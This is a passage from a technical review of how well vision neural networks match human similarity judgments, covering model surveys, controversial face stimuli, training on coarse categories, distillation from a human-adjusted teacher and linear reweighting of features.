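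No model type was best on all four tasks. Among the encoders, DINOv2 best matched human judgments of color similarity but was only average on objects, while CLIP showed the reverse. Correlations between the model rankings on different tasks ranged from 0.15 to 0.62.

### Why surveys leave the causes uncertain

Existing networks usually differ in several ways at once. The five standard ResNets in Muttenthaler and colleagues' results suggest that deeper networks match human judgments less closely, but a second group of ResNets, all trained with the same procedure, shows no such trend.

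| Network | Standard versions: ImageNet accuracy | Standard versions: odd-one-out accuracy | Same training procedure: ImageNet accuracy | Same training procedure: odd-one-out accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.8% | 51.1% | – | – |
| ResNet-34 | 73.3% | 50.9% | – | – |
| ResNet-50 | 80.9% | 49.4% | 76.9% | 51.0% |
| ResNet-101 | 81.9% | 47.4% | 78.6% | 50.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 82.3% | 46.6% | 79.3% | 51.0% |

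The likely explanation is that the three deepest standard networks were trained with a newer procedure, which would also account for their higher classification accuracy. Newer procedures often include label smoothing, which trains a network to be less certain of the correct category, and mixup, which blends pairs of training images. In the controlled comparison, label smoothing lowered ResNet-50's odd-one-out accuracy from 50.9% to 45.8%, and mixup lowered it to 46.7%.

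The success of ViT-G/14 is similarly hard to explain. It was the largest vision transformer then available, and its training set had about three billion images in roughly 30,000 categories. It was trained to treat each category as a separate yes-or-no question, an objective that lowered ResNet-50's score. Something else must have more than offset this, but the survey can't separate the effects of the network's size, the number of images and the categories.

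Adding more networks may not solve the problem. Eight of Muttenthaler and colleagues' networks are EfficientNets, which share a design and much of their training, so they provide less evidence about classification accuracy than eight unrelated networks would. Surveys also include only networks that someone chose to build and release, usually because they were good at a useful task. Such networks may not represent the full range of possible visual representations, as Mahner and colleagues note of their own collection. A property that makes little difference among them could still matter in networks that nobody has trained.

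## Experiments with images chosen to separate the models

Researchers struggle to explain from surveys why networks get different scores. In laboratory experiments, however, very different models often get nearly the same score, as many of the face models did in the 2022 experiment. Recruiting more people doesn't help much when the models predict almost the same judgments. Some researchers therefore generate "controversial" images, designed to make the models disagree.

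### Why rival models tie on ordinary images

Two classifiers that label nearly all photographs correctly must give most of them the same labels, even if they use different features. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020), in *Controversial stimuli*, give the example of telling pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph their pets with phones, and professionals tend to photograph wild animals with better cameras. A network could therefore separate the two groups by traces of the camera and still agree with people on ordinary photographs.

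Guo and colleagues note that faces that differ more in overall shape also tend to differ more in color and skin texture. A network that compares patches of color may therefore rank random pairs of faces by similarity in much the same order as a network that compares head shapes.

Suppose a perfect model has an average correlation of 0.60 with individual people, and a rival model's predictions correlate at 0.95 with the perfect model's. If the rival captures nothing else about people's judgments, its expected score is 0.95 × 0.60, or 0.57. A difference of 0.03 would be easy to miss in a small experiment. With images for which the two models' predictions correlate at only 0.30, the rival's expected score falls to 0.18.

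Choosing images that cover a wide range of dissimilarity did little to separate the models in *Distinguishing representational geometries with controversial stimuli* (Golan, Guo and colleagues, 2022), which used computer-generated faces. Each trial had one pair of identical faces, one pair as far apart as the generator allowed, and four pairs spread evenly in between. The 30 participants agreed closely, so the noise ceiling was high. But all six networks came close to it, and the differences between them were small and mostly not significant. Almost any sensible model can tell identical faces from extremely different ones, so these easy comparisons raise every score.

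### How to generate controversial images

Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte first used the method on classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs. In its simplest form, the score to maximize is the smaller of the probability that model A gives to "7" and the probability that model B gives to "3". If these are 0.9 and 0.1, the image scores 0.1. Software starts from random noise and changes the pixels step by step to raise the score.

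A person's answer can't agree with both models, so each controversial image is evidence against at least one of them and may be evidence against both. For example, many of the images that divided two ordinary classifiers didn't look like any digit to people. Kriegeskorte says in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* (2026) that his group usually finds that all current models are wrong, though some are less wrong than others.

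For similarity judgments, the models have to disagree about the order of image pairs. The 2022 study introduced a procedure for this, and Guo and colleagues used it again in 2026:

1. Treat one network as the truth, and use its distances as if they were human judgments.
2. Measure how well a second copy of that network predicts them. The copy has the same design and training but started from different random weights.
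3. Measure how well the best rival network predicts them.
4. Subtract the rival's score from the copy's score to get the true network's lead.
5. Repeat this with every network as the truth, and adjust the images to increase the leads.

The quantity to maximize is

U = (1/M) Σₘ f(own(m) − rival(m))

where M is the number of networks, own(m) is the score from step 2 and rival(m) is the score from step 3. The function f(x) = −e^(−10x) directs the effort to networks that are still easy to confuse. Raising a lead from −0.1 to 0.1 increases f by 2.35, while raising one from 0.5 to 0.7 increases it by only 0.006.

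The second copy prevents the software from exploiting quirks of a single training run. If two copies of the same network disagree about a set of faces, own(m) is low, and the set is a poor test of the effects of training on a particular task.

Each of a network's 16 layers serves in turn as the ground truth, which makes 96 cases across the six networks. In each case, the network's copy and its rivals each get the score of their best-matching layer. Treating the 96 layers as separate models would waste much of the effort on distinguishing neighbouring layers of the same network.

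The software adjusts the numbers that a face generator turns into a picture, rather than the pixels themselves. The Basel Face Model, the generator used in the 2022 experiments, takes 199 numbers for shape and 199 for skin texture. The software calculates how a small change in each number would alter the picture, the networks' responses to it, and therefore U. It then moves every number in the direction that raises U. This requires a smooth measure of agreement, so the optimization uses Pearson's correlation even though the analysis of human judgments uses Spearman's. Each number must also stay within two standard deviations of the average face, because otherwise the faces quickly turn into caricatures.

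In simulations, Guo and colleagues generated judgments from a third copy of each network and added noise. They identified the source network more often with controversial faces than with random ones.

### Six networks, three kinds of face

In 2022, a network trained on inverse rendering (working out from a picture the settings a graphics program used to create it) significantly outperformed the other five on controversial faces. The random and evenly spread sets produced no clear winner. A second controversial set gave the same result as the first. Guo, Golan and colleagues reported a similar pattern in *Face-Off*, using brain scans of one person's fusiform face area, a region that responds strongly to faces. The controversial faces also raised the noise ceiling in this region, and four of the six networks were significantly below it.

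These studies used only one or two controversial sets each and a single kind of face. The 2026 experiment by Guo and colleagues is much larger and again compares six VGG-16 networks that differ in their training task and training images.

| Training task | Training images | What the network learns to produce |
|---|---|---|
| Inverse rendering | Synthetic faces | The 508 numbers behind each face, including shape, texture, expression, pose and lighting |
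| Face identification | Synthetic faces | Which of 8,631 invented people the face belongs to |
| Face identification | Photographs of faces | Which of 8,631 real people the face belongs to |
| Autoencoding | Synthetic faces | A 500-number summary from which a second network can rebuild the picture |
| Autoencoding | Photographs of faces | The same kind of summary |
| Object categorization | ImageNet photographs | Which of 1,000 categories the object belongs to |

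The participants saw one of three kinds of face:

- **Frontal faces** came from the Basel Face Model and looked straight ahead under identical lighting.
- **Turned faces** came from the same generator, but the two heads in a pair pointed in directions 45 degrees apart. All six pairs in a trial used the same two viewpoints.
- **Photorealistic faces** came from StyleGAN3, a network that generates lifelike portraits with hair, varied lighting and backgrounds. The instructions told people to ignore the background.

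For each kind, the researchers made 12 random sets and 12 controversial ones, giving 72 sets and 5,184 pairs in total. A separate group of 12 people judged each set, so there were 864 participants. To choose the controversial sets, the researchers started with 36 candidates, removed any with unnatural-looking faces, and kept those that best identified the true network in simulations. Each controversial set started from the same random seed as one of the random sets, so the difference between the two comes from the optimization.

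The study excluded about 23% of participants for failing a practice trial, finishing in under eight minutes or giving inconsistent answers on repeated trials, which left 864. The noise ceiling therefore describes attentive people with fairly stable judgments, and is higher than it would be if everyone were included.

### Which networks matched people best

Guo and colleagues plot the average correlations and noise ceilings, and give exact figures for the gaps between them. The gaps below are measured to the ceiling's lower bound, in units of Fisher's z, so a smaller gap means a better match.

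| Network | Frontal, random | Frontal, controversial | Turned, random | Turned, controversial | Photorealistic, random | Photorealistic, controversial | All six |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object categorization (photographs) | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| Face identification (photographs) | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.42 | 0.57 | 0.46 |
| Inverse rendering (synthetic) | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
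| Autoencoding (photographs) | 0.14 | 0.28 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.49 |
| Face identification (synthetic) | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| Autoencoding (synthetic) | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 0.59 |

No two networks differed significantly on random frontal faces, but on controversial ones, the identification and autoencoding networks trained on synthetic faces did significantly worse than the other four. The synthetic-face identification network had 99.95% accuracy on its own task, so high task accuracy doesn't guarantee a close match to human similarity judgments.

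Inverse rendering still had the smallest gap on controversial frontal faces, but its lead over the next three networks was only 0.03 to 0.05 and not significant. Its clear win in 2022 was not repeated in a sample of 12 sets. The earlier analysis tested only for variation between participants, and with so few sets, particular faces may have favored one network. The researchers had also retrained the networks, which could also have changed the result.

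When the heads were turned, some networks differed significantly even on random faces. On the controversial faces, the inverse rendering network and the autoencoder trained on photographs beat all the others. The network trained to identify faces in photographs did poorly, perhaps because such networks rely on cues that change with the viewpoint, as earlier research suggests. The identification network trained on synthetic faces did better, probably because it had learned to recognize the same kind of face in many poses.

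The ranking changed again with photorealistic faces. The network trained to identify faces from photographs matched human judgments best on the random sets and tied for best with the object-categorization network on the controversial ones. The autoencoder trained on photographs, which had been among the best models on turned heads, had the largest gap of all on controversial photorealistic faces. Guo and colleagues suggest that autoencoders keep low-level details that matter little to people because they have to reconstruct every pixel.

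When the researchers combined all six conditions, the networks for object categorization, face identification from photographs, and inverse rendering performed best. These three did not differ significantly from each other, and each significantly outperformed the other three networks. Guo and colleagues conclude that human face perception may be tuned both to infer the physical causes of a face's appearance and to pick out features that distinguish faces in natural images.

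The case for inverse rendering depends on how the conditions are weighted. Four of the six conditions used faces from the generator that this network had learned to invert. If photorealistic faces had half the total weight instead of a third, the network's average gap would be 0.52, compared with 0.47 for each of the other two leading models. It would still rank third, but the three models would probably no longer be tied.

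The evidence for training on photographs is more consistent. In the combined results, both the identification network and the autoencoder did significantly better when trained on photographs than when trained on synthetic images. But the identification network trained on synthetic images was better with turned heads, and the two autoencoders did not differ significantly on photorealistic faces.

### How large the gap to the ceiling is

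Every gap in the table is statistically significant. Even on random frontal faces, where the networks tied, none accounted for everything the participants' judgments had in common.

These gaps are hard to convert into differences in correlation because Fisher's z gives exact matches so much weight. With only six pairs per trial, a prediction sometimes matches a person's order exactly. The correlation is then 1 and z is infinite, so the researchers replaced such correlations with 0.999999, which has a z of 7.25. Swapping two neighbouring pairs lowers the correlation to 0.943 and z to 1.76. Suppose the other participants' average order matches a person's exactly in 8% of trials, and a network is one swap away in those trials. They alone would produce a gap of 0.44, about as large as the smallest combined gap, while lowering the network's average correlation by less than 0.005. The order of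 the networks is less of a concern, but the size of the gap would be easier to interpret without this transformation.

### Does a gap on controversial images apply to ordinary ones?

Average scores on controversial images are low partly because the images are chosen to make the models disagree. If six models' predictions are all uncorrelated with each other, the squares of their correlations with people's shared judgments can add up to at most 1, so if the models are equally good, none can exceed √(1/6), or 0.41. On a random set where all the predictions correlate with each other at 0.90, the same six models could each reach 0.96. Golan, Guo and colleagues therefore use the score on a controversial set to compare models, not as an absolute measure of how good a model is.

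A perfect model could still reach the noise ceiling, because the images were optimized to make the models disagree with each other, not with people. The gap between the best network and the ceiling is therefore evidence that all six models are wrong on some images, but it doesn't show how often they are wrong on faces that people normally see.

The random sets are better evidence on that point. Controversial sampling widened the smallest gap for frontal faces from 0.14 to 0.25, but turning the heads had a larger effect. The smallest gap was 0.50 on random turned faces and slightly smaller on controversial ones. On random photorealistic faces, which are the closest to everyday experience, the best network's gap was 0.42. Adversarial selection therefore does not fully explain the shortfall. If anything, random frontal faces are the unusual case, because their identical poses and lighting remove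 much of the variation on which networks and people differ.

Optimization also did less to separate the networks when the faces were already varied. The difference between the best and worst network grew from 0.06 to 0.26 for frontal faces and from 0.10 to 0.32 for turned ones, but only from 0.30 to 0.31 for photorealistic ones. A researcher who can't generate controversial images may get much of the benefit from more varied natural ones.

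### Why the most predictive layer moves

The middle layers that match people best on frontal faces probably do worse with turned heads because they respond to local patterns at particular places in the picture. Comparing two faces place by place is reasonable when both heads face the same way, but turning one head moves every feature.

Guo and colleagues' suggestion that people draw on several stages of processing may have a parallel in single neurons. *How well do models of visual cortex generalize to out of distribution* found that units from several layers, often two or three, approximated neurons in visual area V4 better than units from one layer did. The best layers also often differed between natural and synthetic images.

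But the shift could also occur because no single layer matches human judgments. The analysis would then select the layer whose errors matter least for the faces being tested, and that layer would change with the faces. A single combination of layers that predicted judgments of all three kinds of face would support the idea that people use several stages, but if the best combination also changed with the kind of face, it would be no better an explanation than a changing layer.

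### What six networks can't settle

All six networks share one design, which makes it easier to attribute differences to training but leaves open whether the results hold for other designs. Guo and colleagues consider the most important networks to test next to be recurrent ones, which process an image repeatedly and can refine their first estimate.

Each training task also has only one implementation, so the results are evidence about these particular versions of the tasks. A different autoencoder, for example, might have done better. The experiment doesn't include every combination of task and images either. Inverse rendering has no version trained on photographs, because nobody knows the exact shape and lighting values behind a photograph. The human comparisons used only one copy of each network, the same one used in the optimization. Requiring agreement with another copy reduces the influence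 of the first copy's quirks but can't exclude it.

The researchers did not fit the networks to the judgments, because fitting can hide the effect of the original training. Part of the remaining gap may therefore come from features that a network has but weights differently than people do.

### Robust classifiers on controversial images

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) later applied the same approach to categorization. The study tested adversarially robust classifiers, which are trained to keep their answer when someone makes tiny changes to an image's pixels to mislead them. Some earlier studies had found that such training makes networks more like human vision.

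The researchers took four of the best robust classifiers and made 1,008 images, each designed to make two of the classifiers disagree. One might confidently answer "lion" and the other "race car". The researchers searched the inputs of an image generator instead of changing pixels freely, so the images contained object-like forms and not just noise. Sixty people then chose between the two labels, with ten people judging each image.

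The four classifiers matched people's choices 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on images made so that each would disagree with another classifier. The majority answer of the other participants matched those choices 85.0% to 86.8% of the time. Even when all ten people gave the same answer, the classifiers did no better than chance.

The classifiers average about 50% by design, because each human answer matches exactly one of the two classifiers that an image divides. An individual classifier could still score much higher. When Reznik and colleagues simulated people whose preferences followed one of the classifiers, that classifier matched 85.5% to 87.9% of their choices. None of the four classifiers stood out in this way with real people.

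The same classifiers did better on images made to divide other pairs, matching 64.6% to 72.0% of people's choices. Another 17 robust classifiers, not used to make the images, averaged 67.3%, while two people agreed with each other 81.3% of the time. Among these 17, the more robust classifiers did not agree better with people. Robust classifiers therefore generally differ from people, but much of the failure on a controversial image is specific to the classifiers it was made to divide.

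This probably applies to the controversial faces too. The comparison between the six face networks is fair because the optimization targeted all of them. But a new network could score higher simply because the faces weren't optimized to separate it from the other networks.

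## Experiments that change how a network is trained

Training experiments avoid the main weakness of surveys, which is that the networks usually differ in several ways at once. Researchers train new networks that differ in only one way, so if their alignment scores differ by more than the usual variation between training runs, that one difference must be the cause. The face networks of Guo and colleagues already allowed a few comparisons like this, including one between two identification networks that differed only in their training images.

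### From 1,000 categories to eight

Mehta and Bonner varied the number of categories that a classifier learns. The usual ImageNet task has 1,000, many of them narrow, such as individual breeds of dog. Young children, by contrast, distinguish living from non-living things well before they can identify narrow types. To create broad classes without asking anyone for labels, the researchers used an existing network:

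1. Pass all 1.26 million ImageNet photographs through the source network, for example CLIP, and rescale each photograph's list of numbers to length 1.
2. Find the principal components of these lists. The first component is the direction in which the photographs vary most, and each later one is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the earlier ones.
3. Split the photographs at the median of the first component, which gives two classes of equal size.
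4. Split all of them again at the median of the second component, which gives four classes, and continue up to the sixth component, which gives 64.

Each photograph's label is a string of binary digits, one for each component. A photograph above the median on the first and third components but below it on the second belongs to class 101. CLIP's first component separates natural from manufactured objects, and its second separates large cats from fruit on branches. The classes differ in size because each median is calculated over the whole collection, not within the groups from the previous split. With eight CLIP-derived classes, the smallest has 94,073 photographs and the largest has 221,129.

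The researchers then trained new networks, starting from random weights, to predict the source network's labels. The main design resembles AlexNet, with five convolutional layers and two hidden fully connected layers. Every network was trained for 20 passes through the same photographs with the same settings, and only the size of the final output layer changed with the number of classes.

Training on fewer classes produced much better agreement with the THINGS judgments. Across 380 concepts, the dissimilarities in a network trained on eight CLIP-derived classes correlated with human dissimilarities at 0.576, compared with 0.392 for a network trained on the usual 1,000 classes. Even the networks trained on only two CLIP-derived classes agreed with the human judgments better than all three 1,000-class networks did.

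The eight-class networks also scored higher than all ten pretrained networks in the comparison, including DINOv3 and two versions of CLIP. They even outscored the CLIP version that had supplied their labels. Mehta and Bonner did not test these differences for significance. The pretrained networks also differ from the eight-class ones in many ways, so only the comparison with the 1,000-class networks is controlled.

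Label smoothing, which all the new networks used, may have exaggerated even that difference. It lowered ResNet-50's agreement with people in the 2023 survey by Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues. If it lowers agreement more with 1,000 classes than with eight, part of the gap comes from combining label smoothing with more classes. It can't explain the whole gap, because the coarse networks also beat the standard pretrained AlexNet, which was trained without it.

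### Which broad classes work

The choice of source network made little difference. Training on labels from AlexNet, CLIP, DINOv3 and a vision transformer significantly outperformed 1,000-class training in 22 of 24 combinations of source and number of classes. The exceptions were the two- and four-class labels from DINOv3. DINOv3 learned without category labels, so the benefit does not depend on a source network trained with human category labels.

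Mehta and Bonner also tried labels that were not derived from a network. In one version, they described each ImageNet category by three distinctions (natural or manufactured, small or large, indoor or outdoor), giving eight classes. A language model proposed the descriptions and the researchers corrected them. The results were broadly similar to those with the network-derived labels. In another version, they replaced each category with a more general term from WordNet, a hierarchy of English nouns. Training with 10, 20 or 57 WordNet classes had an advantage over training with 1,000 classes, but training with two, three or four did not.

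Networks trained on few classes apparently agree well with brain responses only if the classes reflect what is in the picture. When the researchers applied the median splits to the raw pixels of shrunken photographs, the resulting networks agreed with brain responses less well than an untrained network did.

Training on coarse labels also needed little data. Networks trained on ten photographs per ImageNet category, about 1% of the training set, matched human judgments better than a 1,000-class network trained on the full set. However, the splits that defined their labels used the full set and an extensively trained source network. A label with eight possible values carries at most three bits of information about a photograph, but the boundaries between labels depend on what the source network had learned.

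The advantage held for three larger designs, ResNet-50, ConvNeXt and a vision transformer, and was largest for the last two. These results are less certain because each condition had only one training run. The researchers also scored the vision transformers after 20 passes through the data, on a training schedule designed for 90.

### Finer judgments or broader categories?

A higher correlation could mean that coarse training helps a network match the details of human similarity judgments, or only that it separates the broad categories that dominate the correlation. To distinguish these explanations, Mehta and Bonner scored each concept separately. For "cat", for example, they correlated the network's dissimilarities between cat and every other concept with the corresponding human dissimilarities. The eight-class network scored higher than the 1,000-class network for 82% of the 1,854 concepts,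 and its average score was higher in all ten large categories, such as living things and clothing.

That shows the gain is widespread, but not that the network makes finer distinctions within a category. Most of the concepts compared with the cat are not animals, so a network can improve the cat's score just by moving those concepts farther from it. In this invented example, people and two networks rank eight concepts by their similarity to a cat.

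| | Lion | Dog | Horse | Duck | Sofa | Lamp | Bus | Drill | Correlation with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | – |
| Network A | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 0.67 |
| Network B | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 0.76 |

Network A puts the four animals in the right order but mixes them with the objects. Network B orders the animals exactly backwards but scores higher because it separates them from the objects. A correlation restricted to pairs within the same category would distinguish the two cases, but Mehta and Bonner do not report one.

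Their other results suggest that broad categories account for much of the gain. A network that learns only to tell natural things from manufactured ones has no direct incentive to place a cat nearer to a lion than to a duck, and such networks still beat 1,000-class training. The advantage also appears when the researchers reduce each network's representation to its first three principal components, and it persists as they add more. (They made this comparison at the layer that worked best for the coarse network, which may have put the 1,000-class network at a disadvantage.)

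The 1,000-class networks may contain the same information but give it too little weight. When Mehta and Bonner reweighted the features to predict brain responses, the coarse networks came close to the 1,000-class network with eight classes and matched it with 32, but never clearly beat it. They did not run this test on the similarity judgments. In *When does perceptual alignment benefit vision representations?*, Sundaram, Fu and colleagues (2024) similarly say that vision models in general capture many properties of a scene but weight them differently from people.

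Mehta and Bonner give no noise ceiling for the similarity judgments, so their result ranks the networks but doesn't show how much is left to explain. The human matrix comes from the 66-dimensional model of the choices, which combines all the participants. Fitting that model separately to two halves of the participants and correlating the resulting matrices would give one estimate of the ceiling. A correlation of 0.576 would account for 33% of the variance in the human ranks if the ceiling were 1, and 41% if it were 0.90. Much probably remains unexplained, because the 66-dimensional model predicts new choices nearly as well as any model could, which would be unlikely if its similarities were mostly noise.

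### Training on simulated human choices

Another approach is to train networks on human-like similarity itself. The obstacle is a shortage of data. Google DeepMind (2025) explains that the THINGS judgments cover only a few thousand images, too few to train a large vision model. Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels*, a study that *Nature* published in 2025, therefore used the human choices to build a substitute for human participants:

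1. Take a large image–text network called SigLIP as the "teacher", and fit a linear transformation of its features to the THINGS choices. This raised its odd-one-out accuracy from 44.2% to 61.7%.
2. Use the adjusted teacher to group the ImageNet photographs into clusters.
3. Draw 10 million triples, each with two photographs from one cluster and one from another.
4. For each triple, calculate the probability that the teacher assigns to each of the three pairs being the most similar.
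5. Train another network, the "student", to reproduce these probabilities.

The quantity to minimize in the last step is

L = average of Σ p log(p / q) + λ‖θ − θ₀‖²

where p is the teacher's probability for a pair, q is the student's, and the sum covers the three pairs in a triple. The second term penalizes moving the student's weights, θ, far from their original values, θ₀, so that the student keeps most of what it already learned.

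The first term penalizes too much certainty as well as wrong answers. Suppose the teacher's probabilities for a triple are 0.82, 0.10 and 0.08. A less certain student, with 0.50, 0.30 and 0.20, has a loss of 0.22. A student with 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 picks the same pair but has a higher loss, 0.25, because it is far more certain than the teacher.

The students included ImageNet classifiers of three sizes, two networks trained without labels (DINOv1 and DINOv2), an image-captioning network (CapPa), and a smaller SigLIP. On the THINGS choices, the medium-sized classifier, ViT-B, improved from 34.9% to 60.5%, and the small SigLIP from 43.2% to 62.5%. The study's estimate of the noise ceiling is 66.7%.

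As a control, Muttenthaler and colleagues repeated the procedure with a teacher that had never been fitted to human choices. ViT-B then reached 47.5%, gaining about half as much as it had with the full procedure. Part of its gain therefore came from learning from a better network, and the rest came from the human judgments. For the small SigLIP, the unadjusted teacher accounted for only about a sixth of the improvement.

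### The Levels dataset

The THINGS test covers the same 1,854 objects that the teacher was fitted to, and nearly all its triples compare different kinds of thing. For a more informative test, the researchers collected a new set of odd-one-out judgments called Levels from 473 people, using ImageNet photographs. Five people judged each triple. The triples come in three types:

- **Coarse-grained** triples show three different categories.
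- **Fine-grained** triples show three photographs from the same category.
- **Class-boundary** triples show two photographs from one category and one from another.

People were slowest on the coarse-grained triples, with a median of 3.25 seconds, and fastest on the class-boundary triples, with a median of 2.04 seconds. Each cell below shows a network's accuracy in percent before training, after learning from the unadjusted teacher, and after learning from the human-adjusted teacher.

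| Network | Coarse-grained | Fine-grained | Class-boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S classifier | 40.1 / 58.8 / 67.1 | 51.3 / 58.8 / 58.9 | 92.2 / 92.6 / 93.8 |
| ViT-B classifier | 36.1 / 56.2 / 67.7 | 46.0 / 57.0 / 60.0 | 88.7 / 91.7 / 94.0 |
| ViT-L classifier | 35.5 / 57.8 / 68.6 | 40.8 / 57.5 / 59.5 | 93.7 / 93.2 / 94.2 |
| CapPa | 43.0 / 53.6 / 66.1 | 49.4 / 57.2 / 60.2 | 70.4 / 90.9 / 93.1 |
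| DINOv1 | 52.4 / 55.9 / 65.7 | 62.9 / 59.8 / 62.9 | 90.1 / 92.4 / 94.0 |
| DINOv2 | 57.4 / 49.4 / 68.6 | 57.7 / 55.3 / 62.2 | 89.7 / 88.5 / 93.5 |
| SigLIP (small) | 46.9 / 51.7 / 68.5 | 53.4 / 57.4 / 60.9 | 82.0 / 90.8 / 93.8 |
| Agreement between people | 61.9 | 65.9 | 89.2 |

Before the additional training, the largest classifier, ViT-L, was nearly perfect at picking out the photograph from a different category but barely better than chance at judging how three categories relate. This supports the idea that training on 1,000 classes teaches a network little about the broad structure among categories.

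Adjusting the teacher to human judgments mainly corrected that weakness. On coarse-grained triples, the human-adjusted teacher added 8 to 19 percentage points over the unadjusted teacher. On fine-grained triples it added between 0.1 and 7 points, and DINOv1's score was the same after training as before. The pair ratings that Peterson and colleagues collected show a similar pattern. ViT-B's correlation with people rose from 0.09 to 0.70 on their set of mixed objects, but only from 0.23 to 0.45 on the sets that each cover one category. Training with the unadjusted teacher was enough to reach 0.42 on those single-category sets. The teacher had little chance to learn finer distinctions from people because the THINGS choices rarely require them.

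Muttenthaler and colleagues had suggested that networks trained on Ecoset match people less well because Ecoset has fewer categories than ImageNet, 565 instead of 1,000. Mehta and Bonner's experiment makes this less plausible, because reducing the number of classes while keeping the photographs the same improved agreement. On the coarse-grained Levels triples, three of the four designs tested also did better with Ecoset than with ImageNet.

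### Why the students can score above human agreement

After training, all seven student networks scored above the human figure of 61.9% on coarse-grained triples, but that figure is not a ceiling for their scores. Muttenthaler and colleagues compared each network with the majority answer of all five people, but compared each person with the majority of the other four. The majority answer of five people varies less than one person's answer, so it is easier to predict.

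Suppose that for every triple, 70% of people would pick one image and 30% the other. A person would match the majority of four others 61% of the time, counting ties as half, while a perfect model would match the majority of five 84% of the time. But if people were unanimous on 43% of the triples and guessed on the rest, both figures would be 62%. Nearly the same level of human agreement is therefore compatible with very different ceilings. Since one network scores 68.6%, the true ceiling is probably higher than 62%, but the score doesn't establish how much higher. Scoring the networks against individual answers would make them directly comparable with people.

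On fine-grained triples, no student network reached the human score, even though the networks had an easier target. All of them therefore still fail to capture something that people's judgments have in common.

Other evidence supports the improvement on coarse-grained triples without relying on this comparison. Muttenthaler and colleagues used people's response times to measure their uncertainty, and compared them with how evenly each network spread its probabilities over the three pairs. The correlation on these triples was at most 0.18 before training and about 0.5 afterwards. In a follow-up study, people judged cases on which the human-adjusted and unadjusted versions of a network disagreed, and every participant agreed more often with the human-adjusted version.

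### Effects on other tasks

Networks with more human-like similarity also performed better on several practical tasks. When Muttenthaler and colleagues gave the networks one labelled example of each class, performance at classifying photographs improved in 32 of 40 combinations of network and dataset. The networks also did better when the test images showed different subtypes from the training images, such as new breeds of dog. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that networks often misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

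However, students of the unadjusted teacher improved nearly as much at learning from one example, so most of that improvement did not come from the human judgments. The human-adjusted teacher was better in 80 of 110 combinations of network and dataset, a small but statistically significant advantage. The gains were also uneven. SigLIP became slightly worse at recognizing corrupted photographs and artistic renditions, and the networks' judgments of small image patches with different distortions barely changed.

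A network can also agree with people without being good at recognition. The researchers trained one vision transformer from random weights on only the teacher's 10 million triples. It matched the THINGS choices almost as well as the pretrained students, but classified only about 27% of ImageNet photographs correctly after one example per category, compared with 56% for the small SigLIP. The researchers also trained two pretrained networks directly on the THINGS choices, which lowered their accuracy after one example per category under almost all the settings tested.

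Matching human similarity judgments more closely does not always help a network predict how people learn. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (2023) compared 86 pretrained networks with people who were learning categories and numerical relationships from natural images. The study also tested three sets of representations that other researchers had adjusted to match human judgments, and found no consistent benefit.

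## Fitting features to the judgments, and simulations of what a good fit proves

Researchers can leave a network unchanged and fit a transformation of its features to human judgments. This adjusts how much each feature counts faster than training a new network would, and it nearly always raises the alignment score. It is less clear what the higher score proves about the network, because a flexible transformation can make very different networks give similar predictions.

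### From reweighting to mixing features

Suppose a layer has only two units, one that responds to animals and one that responds to brightness.

| | Animal unit | Brightness unit |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 2 | 1 |
| Dog | 2 | 3 |
| Candelabra | 0 | 4 |

By inner product, the similarity is 7 for the cat and dog, 4 for the cat and candelabra, and 12 for the dog and candelabra. The network therefore picks the cat as the odd one out. If brightness counts only a tenth as much, the three similarities become 4.3, 0.4 and 1.2, and the network picks the candelabra, as most people would. This is reweighting, which gives each unit k its own weight:

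sᵢⱼ = Σₖ wₖ xᵢₖ xⱼₖ

Reweighting fails if the units mix the two properties. Suppose that one unit's activity is the animal value plus the brightness value, and the other's is the animal value minus the brightness value. No choice of weights can now make animals count more than brightness. Adding the two units together would solve the problem, because the brightness values cancel. A full linear transformation allows such combinations:

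S = XWWᵀXᵀ

Here X has a row for each image and a column for each of the layer's p units, and W is a fitted p × p matrix. XW holds the transformed features, and S holds the inner product of these features for every pair of images. If W is the identity matrix, S is the unfitted similarity. If W is diagonal, the formula reweights the units. If every entry can vary, each new feature can be any weighted sum of the old ones.

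VGG-19's last hidden layer has 4,096 units, so a full transformation W has about 16.8 million entries, while the 1,854 THINGS images form only 1.7 million pairs. When a layer has more units than there are images, and no image's list of activations is a weighted sum of the others, any set of inner products among those images can be reproduced by some W. A perfect match on the images used for fitting would then be no evidence about the network.

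Regularization limits this freedom by adding a penalty to the quantity that the fitting minimizes. Muttenthaler and colleagues penalized the sum of W's squared entries, which pulls W toward zero. Avitan and Golan replaced this with

λ min ‖W − γI‖²

where I is the identity matrix, ‖·‖² is the sum of squared entries, λ sets the strength of the penalty, and the minimum is over all values of γ. This pulls W toward a multiple of the identity matrix, which leaves the network's choices unchanged. Under a very strong penalty, the first method makes all similarities equal and reduces the network to guessing, while the second returns it to its unfitted choices. With a well-chosen λ, the two gave practically the same accuracy.

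Fitting can also discard information that the similarity judgments don't require. Preliminary experiments in *Improving neural network representations using human similarity judgments* (2023) showed a trade-off between how well a transformed network agreed with people and how useful it was for other tasks.

### Holding out pairs or holding out images

Peterson and colleagues (journal version 2018) gave an early demonstration of reweighting. For each pair of photographs, they multiplied the two images' values on each unit and used the products to predict the human rating. They fitted the weights by linear regression with a penalty on large weights. The table gives the proportion of variance in the human ratings that the best network, VGG, explained.

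| Image set | Human reliability | Unfitted | Fitted, new images | Fitted, new pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 0.90 | 0.58 | 0.74 | 0.84 |
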